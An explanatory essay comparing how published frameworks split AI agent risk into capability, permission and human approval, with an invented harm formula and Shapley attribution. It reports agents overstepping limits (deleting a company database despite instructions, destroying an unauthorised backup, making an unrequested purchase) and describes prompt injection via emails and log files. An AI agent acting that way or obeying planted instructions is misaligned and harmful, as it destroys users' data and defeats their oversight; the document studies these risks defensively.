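# Capability, permission and approval frequency as separate factors in the risk of AI agents

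## What are capability, permission and approval frequency?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent acts on its own errors, so they directly affect files, accounts and other people's systems.

Three factors affect how much harm a deployed AI agent does. *Capability* is what the model can accomplish if nothing stops it, as measured by tests of skill. *Permission* is the set of actions and resources open to the agent. *Approval frequency* is the share of the agent's actions that need a person's approval before they run. Whoever deploys an agent sets all three by choosing a model, granting it access and deciding how often it must ask for approval. Several published schemes divide the risk of agents in similar ways. It is still unclear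 whether this division is sound and which factor contributes most to harm, partly because "contributes most" can mean more than one thing.

### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness (some researchers say scaffold), turns that text into action. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* describes an agent as a short cycle. The model receives a goal and proposes a tool call, the harness runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model proposes no further calls. A tool, according to the programmer Willison, is a function that the harness makes available to the model. The prompt specifies how the model should request it, and the harness finds the request in the model's reply, executes the function and returns the output. Even a command to wipe a disk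 therefore begins as text, and software or a person can step in before the harness runs it.

Suppose a company's database server has almost run out of disk space, and an administrator tells an agent to free some up. The disk holds temporary files, old application logs, last week's backup and the database itself. The model first proposes a command that measures the size of each folder. The harness runs it and returns the list, which has a large folder named "pg_xlog" near the top. The model proposes to delete that folder.

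People were making this mistake long before agents existed. In older versions of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, the `pg_xlog` folder held the write-ahead log, a record of changes that the database needs to recover from a crash. Haas (2016), in *Rename "pg_xlog" directory to "pg_wal"*, explains that the old name led some users to believe that the contents were not critical, with "unpleasant consequences". Paquier (2017), in *Postgres 10 highlight*, adds that when the disk filled up, users were tempted to delete everything in the data folder whose name ended in "log", which corrupts the database.

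Each factor acts at a different point in the loop. When the model proposes a command, its capability determines which commands it can write and how well it understands the previous command's output. Permission applies when the harness checks the proposed command and again while the command runs, because the operating system may block a command that the harness allowed. Approval frequency is how often the harness pauses before running a command to wait for a person to approve or reject it.

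### One server, three settings

Suppose first that only the model changes, while the agent may delete anything on the server and nobody approves its commands. A weak model may fail to find what is filling the disk, or mistake pg_xlog for ordinary logs and destroy the database by deleting it. A stronger model recognizes pg_xlog as the database's write-ahead log and looks for space elsewhere. But it is also better at other tasks. If a deletion fails because the files belong to another account, it may be able to find that account's password in a configuration file and try again.

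Now keep the model and change the access. With read-only access, a wrong idea about pg_xlog ends up as a bad recommendation in a report to the administrator. With the right to delete in the temporary folder alone, an error costs some temporary files. With the right to delete anywhere, the same proposal from the same model destroys the database. Security engineers have an old rule for this, *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access its task needs; here that would mean the temporary files and the old logs. (Read-only access is safer, though hardly safe. An agent that can read customer records and reach the internet can send them out.)

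The remaining setting is approval frequency, the share of actions that wait for a person's approval. If every command waits for the administrator, the frequency is 100 per cent, and the agent can delete pg_xlog only if the administrator allows it. If no command waits, the database is gone before anyone has looked. Most products fall somewhere between. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in list of read-only commands, including the usual ones for listing files and measuring disk use, and it normally runs these without asking. In its Manual mode, a file search with a delete option attached brings up a *permission prompt*, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action. The percentage alone does not show which actions wait. An agent that ran eighteen commands to look around and two to delete would then have an approval frequency of only 10 per cent, but a person would still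 have seen both deletion commands.

Approval frequency also doesn't measure the *catch rate*, the share of harmful proposed actions that an approver refuses. The approver can be a person or a model. Claude Code has an auto mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and in current versions Anthropic makes this the starting mode for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. OpenAI lets users of its coding agent, Codex, send approval requests to a reviewer agent. Approval frequency counts only decisions by people, so it falls close to zero in such sessions even though a model is reviewing actions. A user can also lower it permanently with one click. Besides yes and no, Claude Code's prompt offers a yes that stops the question for all commands of the same form. For shell commands, the saved rule normally carries over into later sessions on the same project.

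*Autonomy* is a related term that authors use in different senses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Approval is only one form of involvement. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a report on a study by Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code shift towards automatic approval but interrupt the agent more often, so their approval frequency drops even though they keep watching the agent.

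### Authorised and executable

"Permission" in ordinary speech covers two things, and an action can have one without the other. An action is *authorised* if someone has told the agent, explicitly or implicitly, that it may take it. It is *executable* if the system lets the agent take it. The administrator who asked for disk space authorised deleting junk, but surely not the database. Deleting the database is still executable if the agent runs under an account with full rights.

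Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the software enforces permission rules, whereas written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted a company's database despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes a related point about employees, who may be able to do something and have formal access to do it, yet hold back because the circumstances call for a second opinion. Professional duty and the prospect of being fired support that restraint, but neither applies to software in any straightforward way.

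Users also leave much of what they authorise unsaid. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task similar to the disk-space request: tidy up a folder of five files. Two were project files, two were trash, and the fifth was an old backup holding the only copy of a set of production passwords. The request authorised deleting the trash, but three of the four agent products also destroyed the backup. Qu and colleagues class this as a failure of authorisation rather than capability, because the agents completed the clean-up. They count an action as "overeager" if it is outside the authorised set and either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive. Real users seldom state in the prompt what they consent to, but doing so made a large difference. On matched pairs of tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of the runs without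 such a statement and in none of the runs with one.

It can also be hard to tell from the settings what an agent can execute. Claude Code lets users write rules that deny an action, force a prompt or allow it, and it checks them in that order. Rules for shell commands match the command's text. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the example of a rule that blocks commands beginning with the usual instruction for deleting a folder but does not stop a script that deletes the same folder. A user who reads the settings file may conclude that the agent cannot delete the folder, when the rule blocks only one way of doing it.

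A *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, closes much of that gap. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces these limits on shell commands and everything they start. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that the limits therefore hold regardless of what the command does.

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do and when it must ask for approval. *Sandbox*, a page of the product's documentation, lists three common sandbox modes (read-only, writing within the project folder, and full access) and three common approval policies (ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask when a task needs to cross the sandbox boundary, and never ask). The settings still interact, because under the second policy the user can approve an action that the sandbox would otherwise block, and that approval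 also grants permission. To avoid counting the same prompt twice, it seems cleanest to count an action that runs after approval as executable and to record the wait under approval frequency.

### Capability and propensity

Nearly any current model can write the command that deletes a database folder, but that doesn't mean it will propose the command when someone asks it to free up disk space. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies, and says a model can have the first without the second. In the narrower sense that matters for harm, *propensity* is how likely a model is to attempt a harmful or unauthorised action that it is able to take.

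A propensity can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models success as most likely when a propensity falls within an "ideal band". On the server, an agent that is too bold deletes the write-ahead log, while one that is too timid asks about every temporary file until the disk is full and the database stops. A skill test also can't replace a test of propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their safety scores.

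Dividing the risk into these three factors is awkward because propensity has no separate place among them. Comparing a weak model with a strong one also compares their propensities, unless something holds those equal. A single incident may not show whether capability or propensity was at fault. The model could have issued the same command to delete pg_xlog because it mistook the folder for old logs, which would be a lack of capability, or because deleting it met the request, even though the model had the relevant knowledge, which would be a fault of propensity.

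An outsider can also supply the harmful aim through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions to redirect an agent in content it reads. Application logs often record text that strangers typed into a website, so an attacker could plant an instruction in the logs to copy the customer table to an outside address. The agent that opens the logs to check whether they are safe to delete would then read that instruction.

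### What "contributes most" can mean

Say the agent has deleted pg_xlog and the company has lost a day of orders. Which factor contributed most?

On one reading, a factor caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. All three factors meet this test. A model that understood the folder would probably have left it alone, an account with read-only access could not have removed it, and an administrator who saw the command might have refused it. The test does not rank the causes, and for a single event there may be no ranking to find. The geneticist Lewontin (2006) made this point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. If two men each lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with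 the volume of bricks.

On a second reading, the question is which factor explains most of the variation between deployments. This can have an answer even when the question about a single case has none, as Northcott (2006) notes in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, but the answer depends on the population studied. For example, a hosting firm might have agents on a thousand database servers, all using the same model and all with the right to delete anything, but with approval required for deletions on only half the servers. Permission explains none of the difference in losses between these servers because it is the same on all of them. Yet cutting access on every server might prevent nearly all the losses. If the firm then made half the servers read-only, permission would explain much of the difference, even though deletion would work the same way as before. Lewontin warned against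 inferring what an intervention would do from a factor's share of the variation.

The third reading is about which factor, if changed, prevents the most harm relative to the money spent, the administrator's time and the useful work the agent no longer does. A company with a budget needs this reading. Restricting an account to two folders might take an hour, once. Approving every command takes attention for as long as the agent runs, and a better model may cost more on every task.

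The answer also depends on the starting point. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) addressed this problem in nuclear plant risk assessment by defining two measures. A safety feature's "risk reduction worth" is its importance for reducing risk further, and its "risk achievement worth" is its importance for keeping risk at its current level. A sandbox that already confines the agent to the old logs has low risk reduction worth, because tightening it would gain almost nothing, but very high risk achievement worth, because removing it would expose the whole database.

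## Who divides agent risk this way, and how do their divisions differ?

Security groups, cloud companies, AI developers and regulators have all published schemes that divide the risk of agents into factors. Most separate what an agent can reach from how closely a person supervises it. Fewer include the model's skill. The words "capability", "agency" and "autonomy" change meaning from one scheme to the next, so two schemes with similar headings may divide the risk differently.

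One way to check whether a scheme's factors are separate is to compare two deployments that differ on only one of them. For example, the disk-clearing agent could run on two servers with the same model and approval rule, but with read-only access on one and permission to delete on the other. If the scheme labels the agent's skill or supervision differently on the two servers, its factors overlap.

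### Where the model's skill goes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of common weaknesses in language-model applications. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, gives three root causes of damage by agents. An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do things the task doesn't need. It has excessive permissions if its account on another system has rights the task doesn't need, and excessive autonomy if high-impact actions go ahead without anyone checking and approving them.

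OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The plugin the developer chose for reading mail can also send it. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP lists one remedy for each cause: a plugin that can only read mail, a mail login with read-only rights, or a rule that the user must review every draft and press "send". With a read-only plugin or login, the assistant cannot send the message this way, but the review rule works only if the user notices something wrong with the draft.

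Functionality and permissions can vary independently, since two assistants can share a plugin and a review rule while one has a read-only login and the other has full access. Both count as permission in the sense used here, because each limits which actions the agent can execute. They are harder to separate when the tool is a command shell, as in Claude Code and Codex. A shell offers nearly every function at once, so only the account's rights or a sandbox limit the agent. OWASP advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools where they can.

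The three causes don't include the model's skill. OWASP mentions a "poorly-performing model" only as a possible trigger, alongside prompt injection, and treats excessive agency as the weakness that lets the damage happen whatever made the model malfunction. This is practical, because a developer can't foresee every way a model might go wrong but can remove the function for sending mail. However, two assistants with the same tools, rights and checks get the same diagnosis, even if one model follows hidden instructions far more often than the other. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the software vendor Superblocks, still gives the same three causes.

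A framework from Singapore seems to take the opposite approach, because it starts from capabilities. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) introduce the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which links each capability of an agent to a list of risks and each risk to a list of controls. The capabilities include running code, making payments and searching the internet. They prefer listing capabilities to listing tools because many tools do the same job, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can do several.

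Khoo and colleagues define a capability as an action that the system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it has. This definition combines the model's skill, its access and its freedom to act without a person. One of their two worked examples, a hypothetical research agent, lacks the capability "tool use" because it has only a search tool and therefore can't choose between tools. Adding a second tool would give it that capability without changing the model. Another capability, "official communication", covers publishing statements for an organisation without human oversight, so an approval step would remove it. The framework therefore doesn't separate capability, permission and approval. That may not matter to a government office that has to review many agents, because a checklist of actions is easy for an office worker to understand and fill in.

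In the two examples, 38 of the risks in the framework's draft register apply to the research agent and 48 to a hypothetical agent that builds web apps. After Khoo and colleagues score each risk for impact and likelihood, 10 remain for the research agent and 25 for the app builder. Part of that gap comes from the imagined companies' different likelihood thresholds rather than from the agents. The app builder's company keeps risks with a likelihood of at least 3 out of 5, while the research agent's company requires at least 4.

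The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates a model's skills from its access. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the voluntary code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale. For developers to consider as possible sources of that harm, it lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances" and other sources. An affordance is roughly something in a model's surroundings that lets it act. The code lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, so two deployments of the same model can differ only in access.

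The code also splits autonomy in two, treating the capacity to operate autonomously as a capability and the level of human oversight as an affordance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats oversight as an affordance. The split makes sense, since a model may be able to work alone for a day even if nobody allows it to. The code lists propensities separately, which settles where to put them, though imperfectly. It counts "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, but an unreliable agent, such as one that mistakes pg_xlog for old logs, may lack capability instead.

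Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recognises the same categories but sets aside two of them, capabilities and propensities. In its *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) write that a framework based on these two would be "intuitive and ideal" but that policymakers could not use it yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a model would need before people could lose control of it, and about what those capabilities consist of, for example whether a model must be able to copy itself before its spread becomes a danger. Nobody knows how much of a capability is too much. Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind based one on how much a model has sped up AI development. Several capabilities below their thresholds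 might also be dangerous in combination.

Stix and colleagues therefore act on three things outside the model. *Deployment context* is the combination of a use and a setting. For example, an AI system that transcribes old documents for an army carries a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities open to the system, and *permissions* are the authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. An agent may have access to a social media site to read posts without permission to publish any, or have permission to publish but no access to the site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives a similar reason for considering deployment, which is when a model's capability is applied to real accounts and the scope of permission determines how far damage can spread.

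This argument is strongest for the catastrophes it was made for. Stix and colleagues exclude ordinary accidents from their definition of loss of control, including one in which an agent deleted a company's database and another in which an OpenAI agent bought something after the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The dangerous capability in such cases is easy to identify, since deleting a folder takes one command. Researchers can also measure how often an agent oversteps, as Qu and colleagues did with their clean-up tasks. A company choosing a model for its servers therefore has less reason to leave capability and propensity out of its risk assessment.

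### Where human oversight goes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its scale entirely on supervision, with five levels named after the user's role. The essay illustrates them with an agent that helps research the use of generative AI, keeping the model, tools, environment and request the same at every level. An *operator* plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of an article. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent and can edit its output or take over at any time. A *consultant* leaves the planning to the agent and gives feedback along the way. An *approver* has to step in only when the agent gets stuck, lacks a password or is about to take a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

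The scale passes the test by construction, since only the user's role changes. The essay also separates autonomy from "agency", which depends on the tools an agent has. In its example, an agent that can use only a calculator, but runs large numbers of calculations in the background without supervision, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

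Approval frequency covers only part of this scale. A collaborator who rewrites the agent's plan may never see a permission prompt, yet has more influence over the result than an approver who answers twenty. A difference in level may also matter less than it seems. The essay concludes that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that can do so only after a simple approval from the user.

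The essay defines autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, but its proposed test of autonomy partly measures capability. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it gets the highest level of autonomy. Otherwise, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. A stronger model needs less help, so a developer who swapped in a better model and changed nothing else could see the agent's level rise.

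Other authors deliberately link capability and autonomy. Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 scale is among those that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares, suggest that higher levels of autonomy come with more capable AI. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) separates the two only partly, with five levels of capability and a separate scale of allowed autonomy. Each capability level sets a maximum for autonomy, and the organisation may choose a lower setting, as it did by one level in both of the deployments described. Two equally capable agents can therefore differ in autonomy, but a weak agent can't have high autonomy. The five-role scale does allow a weak agent high autonomy if its task is simple and well defined.

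Amazon's cloud division, AWS, drew a line between agency and autonomy in November 2025. In AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, agency is the range of actions that an agent may and can take, and autonomy is how far it decides and acts without human intervention. AWS notes that an agent might have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. It then sorts agents into four "scopes", and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

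- In Scope 1, the agent can look up free times, and a person sends the invitation.
- In Scope 2, the agent sends the invitation after the user approves it.
- In Scope 3, the agent sends the invitation without asking.
- In Scope 4, the agent starts the job itself, after a meeting summary shows that six people agreed to meet on Friday.

Each step changes something different. At Scope 2 the agent gains an action, at Scope 3 it loses a check, and at Scope 4 it no longer needs a person to start it. A Scope 3 agent needs no more access to the calendar than a Scope 2 agent does. Yet in AWS's summary table, agency and autonomy rise together at every step, from none to limited, high and full. The table therefore has no row for an agent with high agency and low autonomy, even though AWS mentions such an agent in its definition.

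In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) similarly criticizes the single scale for mixing read and write access with human oversight. Huang gives the example of an agent that watches payments for fraud around the clock and opens its own investigations, but can't block a transaction. Its read-only access would place it in Scope 1 and its independence in Scope 4. Huang replaces the scale with a grid of three kinds of access (read, write, or both) and three levels of oversight. Huang calls the oversight axis "agency level", although AWS uses "agency" for access.

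The grid passes the test, but Huang then multiplies the two ratings into a risk score that contradicts Huang's own judgment. The fraud agent gets 1 for read-only access and 3 for working alone, for a score of 3. An agent that can write but needs approval for everything gets 2 and 1, for a score of 2. Yet in the text, Huang judges the fraud agent to be less risky. Separating access from oversight evidently doesn't settle how much weight each should have.

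Shajari's autonomy scale also seems to overlap with permission, but only at the lower end. Shajari defines autonomy independently of permission and gives it five levels, from A0 to A4. An agent at A1 can only analyse and propose, and cannot itself cause a consequential effect, which seems much like a limit on permission. Going from A2 to A3 changes only oversight, by removing the need for human approval of consequential actions. The top level, A4, adds the power to delegate to other agents.

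Apollo's framework has no separate heading for oversight. Stix and colleagues discuss it under permissions because, they argue, broad permissions reduce it. An agent that may run any code on a machine can do so without the user's knowledge, so in practice the user no longer oversees it. This is partly right, since a user who approves a long script sees only one request, however many files the script changes. But the harness can still stop for approval before every command, even on an account with full rights, so broad permissions alone do not necessarily reduce oversight. Two deployments with the same access but different approval rules would look alike under the framework's three headings unless the assessor recorded the difference under permissions.

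OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation, comes closest to treating access and approval as separate controls. According to the page, the policy of never asking for approval works with every sandbox mode, so one agent can run in a read-only sandbox and another with full access, and neither will ever show a prompt. Conversely, two agents can both have write access to the project folder while one asks before running any command outside a trusted set and the other asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox. Users can also switch from a human approver to the reviewer agent without changing the sandbox mode or the approval policy.

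Codex's sandbox and approval policy are separate settings, but both affect how often it asks for approval. Suppose two users choose the policy under which Codex asks when it needs to go beyond its sandbox, and both want it to edit a file in the project. The edit requires approval if the sandbox is read-only, but not if Codex has write access to the folder. Changing the sandbox can therefore change approval frequency even when the policy stays the same, so a comparison of deployments by approval frequency is partly a comparison of their sandboxes.

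### The schemes side by side

The last column of the table gives the result of looking for two deployments that differ on one factor and match on the others.

| Scheme | Model's skill | Access | Human oversight | Can one factor differ alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Not a cause; a poor model is a trigger | Functionality and permissions | Autonomy | Yes, though a shell blurs functionality and permissions |
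| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Outside the scale | Agency, outside the scale | Five user roles | Yes by definition; less so in the proposed measurement |
| AWS | No separate place | Agency | Autonomy | Yes in the definitions, no in the four scopes |
| Huang | No separate place | Data operations | "Agency level" | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | Set aside, with propensity | Affordances and permissions | Part of permissions | Yes for access and context, no for oversight |
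| Khoo and colleagues | The model is one component | Tools, access controls and "capabilities" | Partly inside "capabilities" | No |
| EU code of practice | Capabilities, with propensities listed separately | Among the affordances | Among the affordances | Yes |
| OpenAI's Codex settings | Outside both settings | Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Yes for the settings, no for the number of prompts |

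Several schemes also include factors beyond the three. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has twelve dimensions (it is separate from the Singapore framework that shares its abbreviation). It scores autonomy and the reach of an agent's access separately, and its other dimensions include control over other agents and harm that builds up as an agent gathers information across sessions. Three additions recur often enough across schemes to matter here: deployment context, reversibility and exposure to untrusted content.

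Deployment context is one of Apollo's three headings, and the Singapore framework includes it in the impact score. Khoo and colleagues rate the deletion of database tables by their app-building agent at 3 out of 5 for impact, partly because the agent only works on a test version of the app. Permission partly covers this already, since a careful list of permissions would distinguish the right to delete a test database from the right to delete a live one. But the list might not show what the data is worth, or that a hospital depends on it.

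Reversibility is harder to fit under permission, because a backup may be stored somewhere the agent can't reach. None of the schemes in the table makes it a main factor, but several include it. The EU code lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can add to a risk. Huang recommends automatic rollback for agents that can write. OpenAI's recommended settings for Codex depend on whether it starts in a folder under version control, where earlier versions of files can be restored. If it does, the recommendation is write access, with approval for anything beyond the folder. Otherwise, it is read-only mode.

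Exposure to untrusted content appears in OWASP's scheme as a trigger, prompt injection, and in the Singapore framework as "external manipulation", one of three ways an agent can fail. Khoo and colleagues give attacks through malicious websites the highest likelihood score, 5 out of 5, for their research agent. OpenAI reduces the exposure in Codex by making web searches use a stored index instead of live pages by default, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. An agent's permissions only partly determine this exposure. Two disk-clearing agents may have identical rights to read application logs, but if strangers can write text into the logs on only one server, only that server's agent can pick up an attacker's instructions from the logs.

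## How do the three factors combine into expected harm?

One problem with Huang's risk score is that it multiplies ratings, and an oversight rating of 3 doesn't represent three times as much of anything as a rating of 1. Multiplication makes more sense for quantities a company could count, such as the number of harmful commands an agent proposes and the share of them that the system would run.

### A formula for expected harm

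The following formula is an illustration invented for this comparison, and nobody has tested it against data:

**H = N × p × r × (1 − f × d) × s**

The formula follows harmful actions through the agent loop and removes some at each stage. The agent proposes N actions in some period, and p is the chance that any one of them is harmful. A share r of the harmful actions is executable, including actions that run only after approval. A share f of the executable harmful actions goes to an approver, which may be a person or a model, and the approver refuses a share d of those, called the catch rate. Approvers therefore stop a share f × d of the executable harmful actions, and the remaining share, 1 − f × d, goes ahead. The last term, s, is the mean severity of the harmful actions that go ahead, in a unit such as money or lost working hours. H is the expected harm in the same unit.

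Capability affects N, p and r. An agent that can manage longer jobs will probably propose more actions, which raises N. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p. Propensity also belongs in p, because p includes harmful proposals whatever their cause. A stronger agent may also get around obstacles that would stop a weaker one, which raises r.

Permission affects both r and s. Read-only access lowers r. If the company instead moves the agent from the live database to a test copy, the agent can still delete data, but the deletion does much less harm, so s falls.

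p and r are easy to confuse because a failed attempt does no visible damage. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured attempts and successes separately. Under one kind of pressure, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82 per cent of cases and succeeded in 41 per cent. This suggests that r is about a half, but the estimate is rough because the two rates come from different test conditions. Counting only successes would have missed about half of the attempts, and more of those might have succeeded with wider permissions.

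Approval frequency affects both f and d, often in opposite directions. If the harness asks about every action, every harmful one reaches an approver and f is 1, but a person who has to answer hundreds of prompts may stop reading them, which lowers d. Approval frequency differs from f, which is the share of executable harmful actions that reach an approver, whether human or automatic. A harness that rarely asks can still have a high f if the few actions it asks about include most of the harmful ones.

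### The disk-space agent in numbers

As an invented example, suppose a company's disk-clearing agent proposes 10,000 actions over several months, and one in a thousand is harmful. If the agent's account has the rights to carry out 60% of those ten harmful actions (r = 0.6), the system would run six and the other four would fail.

The table combines the invented inputs with catch rates from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that paid testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent. The third row also uses an invented value, f = 0.8, and assumes that a person who sees few prompts stays as alert as the testers were early on.

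| Setting | Executable harmful actions | f | d | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 6 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.7 |
| The same, with r halved | 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.85 |
| A person approves a few selected actions | 6 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 5.2 |
| An automatic reviewer checks every action | 6 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.7 |

When a person approves everything, approval frequency is 100 per cent and 5.7 harmful actions go ahead. With the automatic reviewer, approval frequency is close to zero and 0.7 go ahead. Approval frequency alone is therefore a poor guide to harm, which depends on the product of f and d.

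The two settings with human approval let through similar numbers of harmful actions but take very different amounts of time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide on a conventional approval prompt. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 prompts would take about 45 hours and stop an average of 0.3 harmful actions. If the selective harness asked 200 times, reviewing its prompts would take less than an hour and stop an average of 0.8.

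Selective prompts beat constant ones in this example as long as d stays above 6.25 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.0625 is 0.05. But d might not rise as far as 17 per cent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), standing policies decided some of the agent's actions, so fewer reached a prompt. Participants approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions that still reached one, compared with 40.3 per cent in a human-in-the-loop condition. Those remaining actions may have been harder to judge, so the study doesn't show that the policies made people less careful. But it is a reason not to assume that people who get fewer prompts will refuse more of the harmful actions they are asked about.

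Halving r has the same effect as halving N, p or s, so the formula doesn't show which of the four matters most. That depends on how far a company can change each one and how much effort that takes. A sandbox might cut r to a hundredth of its value in an afternoon, while there may be no model on the market that would cut p by a similar amount.

Capability is harder to place because it changes several terms at once. Suppose a stronger model proposes half as many harmful actions per thousand, so the company gives it three times as much work. The model also gets around a few more obstacles, which raises r to 0.7. With a person approving everything, about 10 harmful actions go ahead instead of 5.7, even though the rate falls to 3.3 per 10,000 actions.

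### Why there is no single share of harm

Expected harm is a product, so it can't be divided into percentages due to each factor, as a sum could. Setting N, p, r or s to zero removes all the harm, which makes each factor seem responsible for all of it. Lewontin's example of the bricks and the mortar illustrates the same problem.

Each factor's share of a change is easier to define than its share of a total, but it depends on the order in which the factors are changed. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) illustrates this with a sales forecast. A model predicts a price of $2 and sales of 16 units, for a total of $32. The true figures are $1 and 10 units, for a total of $10, so the forecast is $22 too high. Correcting the price first removes $16 of the gap and leaves $6 for volume, so price looks like the bigger error. Correcting the volume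 first removes $12 and leaves $10 for price, so volume looks like the bigger error.

The same thing happens with the agent. If the company halves r and replaces the tired human approver with the automatic reviewer, the number of harmful actions that go ahead falls from 5.7 to 0.33, so the two changes together prevent 5.37.

| Method | Credit to tighter permissions | Credit to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
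| Permissions first | 2.85 | 2.52 |
| Reviewer first | 0.33 | 5.04 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley) | 1.59 | 3.78 |
| Logarithms | 1.31 | 4.06 |

Averaging over every possible order gives the *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are the two changes. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) explains an equivalent method, which is to calculate the interaction between the factors and divide it equally among those that produce it. Separately, the two changes would prevent 2.85 and 5.04 harmful actions, a total of 7.89. That is 2.52 more than they would prevent together, because either change would stop some of the same actions. Subtracting half of the 2.52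 from each figure again gives 1.59 and 3.78.

Mei and Lin also adapt a method based on logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. It divides the total reduction in proportion to the logarithm of each change. Halving r counts for 0.69, and cutting the share that goes ahead from 0.95 to 0.11 counts for 2.16, so the reviewer gets about three quarters of the credit. Neither method depends on the order of the changes, yet they give different answers. The logarithmic method also fails if a sandbox makes r zero, because zero has no logarithm. Mei and Lin replace zeros with a very small number, but the smaller that number is, the more credit the sandbox gets.

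The Shapley value of each change also depends on which other changes are included. If the company adds a model that halves p, there are six orders to average, and the reviewer's credit falls from 3.78 to 2.94, although the reviewer works as before. The new model and the tighter permissions get 1.30 each. In practice, a new model would change N and r as well as p, so the company would have to estimate the harm for all eight combinations of old and new model, permissions and approval.

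*Elasticities* can be used instead of shares. An elasticity is the percentage change in harm when one term rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. It is 1 for N, p, r and s. For d it is −fd/(1 − fd), and f has the same elasticity because the two appear only as a product. With the tired approver, fd is 0.05 and the elasticity is about −0.05, so raising the catch rate by 1 per cent reduces harm by only about 0.05 per cent. With the automatic reviewer, fd is 0.89 and the elasticity is about −8. Raising d by 1 per cent, from 0.89 to 0.8989, cuts the proportion that goes ahead from 0.11 to about 0.101, which reduces harm by about 8 per cent.

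Each extra percentage point of the catch rate d prevents 0.06 harmful actions, so improving a low rate prevents as much harm per point as improving a high one. Those 0.06 actions are a larger percentage of the harm when less harm is left. Elasticities also describe only small changes. Replacing the tired approver with the automatic reviewer multiplies d by almost 18, so the elasticity of −0.05 can't be used to estimate how much harm that prevents.

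### When the terms move together

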